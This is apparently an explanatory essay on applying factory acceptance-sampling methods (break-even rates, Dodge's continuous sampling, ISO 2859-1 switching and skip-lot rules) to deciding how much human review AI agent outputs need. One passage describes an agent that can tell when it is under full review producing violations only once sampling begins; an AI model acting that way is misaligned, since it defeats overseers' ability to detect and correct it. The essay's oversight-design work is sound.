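An operator with several categories has to divide the total number of violations it will tolerate among them. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) similarly splits a total failure rate for a car's emergency brakes among conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, weighting each condition by how often the car meets it. Suppose an operator allows ten violations a year across one category with 5,000 outputs a year and another with 500. If both get the same tolerable rate, 0.18 percent, the small category needs more than three years of clean reviews to qualify. If each gets five violations,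 both can qualify in about seven months, at tolerable rates of 0.1 and 1 percent. This split works only if a violation does about as much harm in either category.

### The break-even rate

One way to justify a tolerable rate is to compare the cost of reviewing with the losses it prevents. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *L* the loss from one violation that takes effect. A review prevents that loss with probability *ps*, so it is worth doing as long as *psL* is greater than *c*. The break-even rate is

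*p* = *c* / (*sL*)

If a review costs $0.50, a violation costs $500 and the reviewer catches 90 percent of violations, the break-even violation rate is $0.50/$450, or about 0.11 percent.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a similar rule in 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective share is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before shipping it, so a bad part costs only a repair. Many AI outputs get no later test, so for them *L* has to include harm that nobody notices for months.

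Establishing a rate below 0.11 percent would take about 2,700 clean reviews if the reviewer catches every violation, and 2,995 if the reviewer misses a tenth of them. The operator can calculate the second number without knowing the catch rate, because review stops being worthwhile when *ps*, the rate of caught violations, falls below *c*/*L*, and the operator can measure *ps* directly from a record of confirmed blocks.

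| Cost of one review | Loss from one violation | Break-even rate of caught violations | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | 1% | 299 |
| $0.50 | $500 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $0.50 | $50,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| $0.01 | $500 | 0.002% | about 150,000 |

Showing that the violation rate is low enough takes about 3*L*/*c* reviews at *c* each, so the total cost is about three times the loss from one violation, whatever each review costs. That is $1,500 in the second row and $150,000 in the third, where few operators would spend that much to find out whether they can stop reviews that cost $0.50 each.

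A high break-even rate can also result from a poor reviewer. With the 13.6 percent catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the break-even rate rises to 0.74 percent. This means that the reviewer isn't worth paying, not that a violation rate of 0.74 percent is tolerable, so the operator should look for a better reviewer before giving up on review.

False blocks add to the cost of reviewing. If each one wastes *d* dollars of work, the break-even rate becomes

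*p* = (*c* + *fd*) / (*sL* + *fd*)

Suppose *d* is $20. A false-block rate of 0.4 percent raises the break-even rate only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent, but a rate of 8.5 percent, like that of auto mode's fast filter alone, raises it to 0.49 percent. If a model review costs one cent, false blocks account for most of the expense even at 0.4 percent, because they add an average of eight cents per output. Including false blocks reduces the number of clean reviews needed in the last row of the table from about 150,000 to about 16,600, provided that a person checks the blocks and counts only real violations.

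### Expected rate or upper bound

The break-even formula is about average losses, so strictly it should use the expected violation rate rather than the upper bound. After a clean record, the upper bound is about three times the expected rate. With a uniform prior on the rate of caught violations, the expected rate in the $500 example falls below 0.1 percent after about 1,000 clean reviews, while the upper bound takes 2,995. An operator who waits for the upper bound to fall that far will probably pay for about 2,000 reviews that cost more than they save.

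That argument is good when violations are frequent, small and similar, because the losses average out over many categories. It is weaker when one bad category could lose the operator an important customer, because a low average does little to offset that loss. The expected rate also depends on the choice of prior. Graduating a category too early is harder to correct than graduating it too late, because the reviews that would have exposed the mistake have stopped.

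However, using the bound can be less cautious than using the expected rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a risk assessment has to quantify both a claim and the confidence in it. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent sure that a category's violation rate is at most 0.1 percent, but thinks that otherwise an unnoticed change to a data source might have pushed it to 10 percent. The expected rate is then up to 0.6 percent (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10), six times the bound. An operator who put 0.1 percent into the break-even formula would badly underestimate the losses.

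The expected violation rate is the better guide when mistakes are minor and reversible, as long as the prior comes from audited categories. The upper bound is better when a single violation would do significant harm or when other people would bear the losses. In either case, the operator should ask what would happen if the category turned out to have a high violation rate.

### When a few violations cause most of the harm

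*L* is an average too, and past violations can give a poor estimate of it. Suppose 99 in 100 violations cost $50 and the other costs $45,000. The average is about $500, and about 90 percent of that comes from the rare kind. An operator who has seen 20 violations has an 82 percent chance of having seen only $50 ones. In that case, the operator would set *L* at $50 and calculate a tolerable rate ten times too high.

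Grading violations by the harm they could do and setting a budget for each grade is safer. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An operator might accept fifty violations a year near the bottom of this scale and one every few years at 7. By the 3/*B* rule, about three weeks of clean reviews can show that violations are within the first budget, but the second would take most of a decade or longer.

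### Categories that never graduate

Some designers conclude that a clean record should never reduce oversight of certain actions. In OATS, these are the 13 classes with a severity rank of 75 or more. Taneja and Weber's reason is that a clean record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Anthropic goes further with some actions by designing auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

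The arithmetic supports these rules. If a violation would cost $5 million and a review costs $0.50, it takes about 30 million clean reviews to show that the violation rate is below break-even. The $5 million is a guess, since nobody has a record of such losses to average. In other categories, a later check can limit the damage from wrongly reducing oversight, but it can't retrieve a leaked password.

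The main objection is that full review doesn't eliminate harm either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Similarly, among Anthropic's flagged agent sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading. Still, keeping a person in charge of severe actions reduces harm only if that person catches some of the harmful ones.

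On this view, the operator should compare the expected harm under each arrangement. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 severe actions a year, 10 of them violations, and the catch rates match those in Anthropic's tester study.

| Review | Violations that take effect per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Testers alone | 8.6 |
| Auto mode alone | 1.10 |
| Auto mode, then testers | 1.04 |

Adding the testers to auto mode prevents only 0.057 violations a year. If each violation costs $500, that saves $28 for about $5,000 of reviewing. If each costs $1 million, it saves $57,000, so even a very inattentive second reviewer is worth paying. For the most severe actions, the comparison therefore supports adding layers of review rather than reducing human review.

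The objection works against a rule that requires human review regardless of how much it catches, but it doesn't show that a clean record is enough. An operator can reasonably replace a reviewer of severe actions with one that has a higher measured catch rate, as long as every such action is still reviewed. Keeping the severe category small also helps, since the testers caught more at the start of a session than after fifty prompts. Better still, the operator can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by having the agent move deleted files to a folder that empties after thirty days. Deletions then belong in a category that can graduate to reduced oversight.

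### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers have long had to meet far lower rates, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement isn't absurdly strict. But proving that a system meets it is hard. They calculate that after any period without a failure, someone with no prior belief about the system should give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. So to have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, you would first have to observe a billion hours without one. Similarly, after 299 clean reviews and with a uniform prior, there is about an even chance that the next 299 outputs include a violation.

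In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system handles only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They considered this irrelevant to flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but many categories of AI output resemble the slow system. An AI that writes a weekly report would take years to build up a record in normal use, but testers can run it overnight on thousands of stored requests. Reviewers must then judge thousands of reports, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking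 an answer often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly argue that when inexpensive simulation makes testing fast, confidence is limited by whether testers can trust the program that marks the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini also complain there that readers credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they never proposed. The reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He connects this to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, and warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Operators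 therefore still have reason to make cheap improvements after reaching the tolerable rate.

Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests certifying a new aircraft for, say, its first six months and a small fleet, then using that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one. An operator could similarly release a category in growing batches. With a uniform prior, 2,995 clean reviews justify 95 percent confidence that the next 157 outputs will all be clean. The risk still accumulates. About 14 such batches would double the record, and the chance that all of them will be clean is only about one half. But the operator can stop after the first bad batch, provided somebody checks each batch for violations before releasing the next.

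### Who chooses the rate

Taneja and Weber leave the tolerable rate to the operator, because a two-person startup and a regulated bank can reasonably differ. That is fair when the operator bears the losses. But if $400 of each $500 loss falls on a customer, operators who count only their own $100 get a break-even rate of 0.56 percent, five times the rate based on the full $500.

Levy and Perl's proposal, published in April 2026, would take the choice away from the developer of a high-risk system. It has two stages:

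1. A competent public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and publishes both.
2. Testers compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate over those inputs. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the published figure.

Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. Measuring cars can't settle that tradeoff, and they argue that engineers can't settle it for AI either. Publishing the figure first lets the people affected contest it and prevents anyone from picking a threshold to fit the results. They report that no major jurisdiction has yet set such figures. They suggest that standards bodies, including IEEE, ISO and the aviation body EUROCAE, turn agreed figures into enforceable standards.

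The second stage is less convincing. Their method slightly alters each test input many times and estimates how often the alterations would cause an error, assuming that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors, and that a certificate does not cover inputs outside the tested range. They also bound the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which they admit is very conservative. With no failures observed, it requires about 15,000 trials to show a rate below 1 percent, compared with 299 for the exact bound. With the same inequality, the one-in-a-billion target in their braking example would require about 2 × 10^18 test images at 99 percent confidence. An authority could keep the first stage and use an exact bound for the second.

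A regulator is unlikely to set a maximum violation rate for a company's weekly sales summaries. A customer can write one into a contract, an insurer can make one a condition of cover, and within a company the manager who would answer for a violation can set it. Whoever chooses the rate should record it and the assumed loss before the reviews begin. Otherwise, someone who has found five violations in 1,049 reviews could easily decide that 1 percent was acceptable all along.

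## How much review should remain after graduation?

A category's violation rate can rise after it graduates, and the operator finds out only if somebody is still looking.

"Reduced oversight" can mean no review, review of a random sample before outputs take effect, or review after they have taken effect. The table compares these options for 1,000 outputs, assuming that the category's violation rate has risen to 5 percent and that the reviewer catches 90 percent of violations.

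| Remaining review | Violations that take effect | Violations the operator learns about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| 10% sample, before outputs take effect | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% sample, afterwards | 50 | 4.5 |
| Every output, afterwards | 50 | 45 |

Reviewing a tenth of the outputs prevents less than a tenth of the violations. A sample is useful mainly because it helps the operator see when to bring back full review. Hryniewicz (2011) reports a matching result about costs in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a survey of factory inspection plans. If the violation rate never changes, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule. Sampling can be the cheapest choice only if the rate may cross the break-even point.

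Review after the fact suits actions that an operator can undo. AWS gives its most trusted agents full access and only audits them afterwards, but its design records the system's state before each action so that operators can restore it. Violations can also accumulate before anyone reviews them. If someone reads the log every Friday, a category with 100 outputs a week and a 5 percent violation rate will produce about five violations between readings.

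### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge's 1943 plan for production lines combines full review with sampling. For AI outputs, the steps are:

1. Review every output until *i* in a row are clean.
2. Then review only a fraction *f* of outputs, chosen without bias.
3. As soon as a sampled output turns out to be a violation, go back to step 1.

The reviewer corrects or removes every violation found in either phase. Hryniewicz lists three ways to choose the sample: pick each output with probability *f*, take every *n*th output, or take one at random from each group of *n*. Taking every *n*th output is risky if the work follows a schedule. For example, if there is one report each weekday, a reviewer who takes every fifth report will only see reports from one day of the week.

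If 5 percent of a category's outputs are violations and the reviewer makes no mistakes, full review with *i* = 59 lasts 392 outputs on average, by the waiting-time formula for runs. With *f* = 10 percent, each output during sampling has a 0.5 percent chance of being a violation that the reviewer sees, so sampling lasts 200 outputs on average. Those 200 outputs contain an average of ten violations, and the reviewer finds only the last. Nine violations therefore get through in a cycle of 592 outputs, or 1.5 percent of outputs. With *i* = 10, full review lasts only about 13 outputs, and nine violations get through in 213 outputs, or 4.2 percent.

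The general formula, with *q* = 1 − *p*, is

average rate that gets through = *p*(1 − *f*)*q*^*i* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*^*i*]

| True violation rate | Rate that gets through, *i* = 10 | *i* = 59 | *i* = 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.83% | 0.31% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.18% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 9.8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
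| Worst case | 10.0%, at a true rate of 18% | 1.8%, at 3.5% | 0.37%, at 0.7% |

The worst case is called the *average outgoing quality limit*. It occurs at a moderate violation rate, because good categories have few violations and very bad ones rarely leave full review. With 10 percent sampling, the limit is roughly 1.1/*i*. An operator can rely on this limit without knowing the true violation rate, as long as the plan's assumptions hold.

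The run of clean reviews and the continued sampling both matter. Suppose the operator requires 59 clean reviews in a row and then stops reviewing. A category with a 5 percent violation rate will eventually graduate, and after that 5 percent of its outputs will be uncaught violations. If the operator instead samples 10 percent of outputs from the start and never returns to full review, the uncaught rate is 4.5 percent. Using both the run and the sampling lowers it to 1.5 percent.

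Newlin's promotion rule has the same structure as Dodge's plan, with a sample of one in five. Its limit is 6.6 percent for internal tasks, which need ten clean runs, and 3.4 percent for external tasks, which need twenty.

To reach the same limit, an operator who samples fewer outputs needs a longer run of clean reviews first. For a limit of 1 percent, sampling half of the outputs requires a run of 28, sampling a tenth requires 110, and sampling a hundredth requires 262. With lighter sampling, reviewers also take much longer to notice that a good category has gone bad.

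### What the limit assumes

Dodge assumed that the process was in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still has a limit without this assumption, though a different one. According to Hryniewicz, it is

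(1 − *f*) / (1 + *if*)

For a run of 59 and a 10 percent sample, this is 13 percent, about seven times Dodge's limit. That rate would occur if a process produced no violations for 59 outputs under full review and then nothing but violations until a sample caught one. On average, nine violations would get through in each cycle of 69 outputs. Hryniewicz cites a critic who compared this to an "evil demon" outwitting the inspector. Such behavior is unlikely in a factory but more plausible for an agent that can tell whether its outputs are under review, so the operator should hide from the agent whether full review or sampling is in effect and which outputs are sampled.

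Dodge also assumed that inspection catches every violation. If the reviewer catches 90 percent, the rate that gets through in the 5 percent example rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. With the 13.6 percent catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study, it rises to 4.9 percent, so the plan achieves almost nothing. The 1.8 percent limit also no longer holds. If every output in a category were a violation, a reviewer who catches 90 percent would almost never release the category from full review, but a tenth of its outputs would still get through. An operator therefore needs to measure the catch rate with audits before relying on the plan.

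### How long deterioration goes unnoticed

With a 10 percent sample and a catch rate of 0.9, the reviewer has a 9 percent chance of catching any given violation. On average, the first violation caught is about the 11th to occur (1/0.09). The violation rate doesn't affect this number, only how long it takes to reach it.

| Violation rate after the change | Average outputs until the first catch | Time at 20 per working day |
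|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,111 | over 2 years |
| 1% | 1,111 | 11 weeks |
| 5% | 222 | 11 working days |
| 20% | 56 | under 3 working days |

The first catch can take much longer than average. About one time in twenty, at least 32 violations get through before it. With a 1 percent sample, the first violation caught is, on average, the 111th.

For this reason, Dodge added a second requirement, which Hryniewicz describes as a limit on the chance that sampling would miss every defect among the next *N* items after the defect rate jumped to an unacceptable level. If the violation rate jumps to 10 percent and the reviewer is perfect, a 10 percent sample has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation within the next 299 outputs. A 1 percent sample needs 2,995 outputs for the same chance.

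An operator can also choose the sample by cost. Suppose the category deteriorates about once in every *M* outputs and has few violations before then. Sampling costs *fcM* over that period, where *c* is the cost of one review. The violations that get through before the first catch cost about *L*/(*fs*), where *L* is the loss from each and *s* is the catch rate. The total is lowest at

*f* = √(*L* / (*scM*))

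If a review costs $0.50, a violation costs $50, the catch rate is 0.9 and the category deteriorates once in 5,000 outputs, the best sampling rate is about 15 percent. If a violation costs $500, the rate is 47 percent. If a violation costs more than $2,250, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the category should stay under full review. *M* is the least reliable input, because few operators know how often their categories deteriorate.

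Operators shouldn't wait for sampled reviews to reveal changes they make themselves. If a new model makes the old review record invalid, they should return the category to full review on the day of the change.

### Inspecting batches

Many AI systems produce outputs in batches, such as a nightly run of product descriptions. Factories inspect batches by sampling each one and accepting it if the sample has few enough defects. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example in which inspectors take 50 items from a batch of 2,000, accept the batch if the sample has at most two defects, and otherwise check and correct the whole batch. Under this plan, on average, at most about 2.7 percent of the items that leave inspection are defective.

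The international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also known as ISO 2859-1. According to Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), it grew out of plans that the US Army and Navy developed during the Second World War. ISO now recommends it for records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Inspection starts at a normal level and becomes stricter or lighter according to switching rules, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarizes in a chart:

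| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 batches fail among 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A "switching score" reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened to none, with inspection discontinued | 5 batches fail under tightened inspection |

The last rule is worth copying, because a category that keeps failing needs repair rather than more review. Hryniewicz describes a similar rule in a US military standard for Dodge-type plans. If full inspection reaches a set length without the required run of defect-free items, inspection stops until someone takes corrective action.

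Göb and colleagues criticize the older approach behind the standard because it decides whether to accept a batch without estimating the batch's quality. An operator can easily decide whether to accept a batch and estimate its quality. A 10 percent sample of 20 outputs a day gives about 500 reviews a year, and if all are clean, the upper bound on that year's error rate is 0.6 percent.

The 2026 edition also adds *skip-lot sampling*, in which inspectors leave some batches unchecked. Dodge introduced the method in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). It works like his earlier plan, but with batches instead of single items. After *i* batches in a row pass, inspectors test each later batch with probability *f*, and they go back to testing every batch when one fails.

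Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated this for US Army ammunition. After six good batches in a row, each later batch had a 10 percent chance of being tested. When every batch was acceptable, skipping eliminated 87 percent of the tests and did no harm. When quality drifted over time, it avoided 37 percent of the tests, and the share of bad batches that inspectors accepted rose from 16 to 20 percent. But when quality varied so erratically that six good batches were poor evidence about the seventh, that share rose from 30 to 80 percent.

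Boarnet and Powell also tested a Bayesian version in which old results lose a fifth of their weight with every new batch, including skipped ones. As inspectors go longer without testing, they become less certain of the quality and more likely to test the next batch. At its more cautious setting, this version handled drift well, saving 23 percent of the tests while accepting 16.7 percent of bad batches. But it still accepted 71 percent of bad batches when quality was erratic. So if the quality of an AI system's batches depends mostly on which customer sent the request, an operator should sample within every batch rather than skip some.

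### When to return to full review

Dodge's plan returns to full inspection after a single defect. Hryniewicz calls this the plan's "weakest point" because frequent changes in the amount of inspection are hard to organize. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that continues sampling after the first defect and returns to full inspection only if a second soon follows.

A *cumulative-sum chart* also allows for isolated violations, but each one counts for longer. It works like the score in Wald's test, except that the total never falls below zero, so a good record can't build up unlimited credit. Suppose each violation adds 100 points, each clean review subtracts one, and the category returns to full review at 150 points. Two violations trigger a return if no more than 50 clean reviews separate them. Three violations with 60 clean reviews between each also do so (100, 140, then 180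 points), although no two of them would be enough alone.

The table compares these rules for a 10 percent sample and a perfect reviewer.

| Rule for returning to full review | Average sampled reviews before return, at a rate of 0.2% | At 1% | At 5% | Violations that get through first, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | 500 | 100 | 20 | 9 |
| Second violation after at most 50 clean reviews | 5,700 | 350 | 42 | 19 |
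| Cumulative sum reaches 150 | 5,500 | 330 | 41 | 19 |

Waiting for a second violation makes unnecessary returns to full review about eleven times less frequent, but doubles the number of violations that get through after quality deteriorates. At these settings, the cumulative-sum rule is only slightly better than the simpler two-violation rule. Hryniewicz reports examples by P. D. Bourke in which cumulative-sum plans returned to full inspection much less often than Dodge-type plans with the same average outgoing quality limit.

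Which rule is cheaper depends on the category's daily volume. Suppose a review costs $0.50, a violation costs $50, and the category needs 59 clean reviews in a row to leave full review. At 20 outputs a day and a 0.2 percent violation rate, the first-violation rule triggers one unnecessary return to full review a year, which costs about $31. Waiting for a second violation would let through about ten more violations after each deterioration, a loss of nearly $500. Returning at the first violation is cheaper even if the category deteriorates only once in 15 years. At 2,000 outputs a day, unnecessary returns cost about $3,100 a year, and the cumulative-sum rule is cheaper unless the category deteriorates as often as every two or three months.

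*The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja, proposes that the system automatically demote a skill when its correction rate passes a threshold or its inputs look too unfamiliar. But at the highest level of autonomy, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate may stay low even if quality falls, because nobody is reading the outputs. The paper recommends planting test cases to check that reviewers are paying attention. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of ordinary outputs for the correction rate to reflect quality.

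AWS demotes an agent immediately when its safety score drops below a minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. An agent needs a score of 96 to enter the top tier but stays there until its score falls below 91. This gap helps prevent small fluctuations in the score from repeatedly moving the agent between tiers, but a false injection alarm still demotes it whatever its score.

Under the first-violation rule, false blocks can make a category switch often between sampled and full review. With auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a category with no violations would return to full review after an average of 250 sampled reviews. If it then needed 299 clean reviews in a row to return to sampling, the operator would end up reviewing 27 percent of all outputs instead of 10 percent. With the 8.5 percent rate of auto mode's fast filter alone, the category would practically never leave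 full review.

The operator can avoid most of this by making the first return to full review provisional. Full review resumes as soon as the reviewer blocks a sampled output, and a person then checks whether the block was correct. If it was false, sampling resumes. If it was a real violation, the category has to complete a new run of clean reviews. At 20 outputs a day and a 0.4 percent false-block rate, a person would check a false block about twice a year, and each day of full review during the check would cost about $10.
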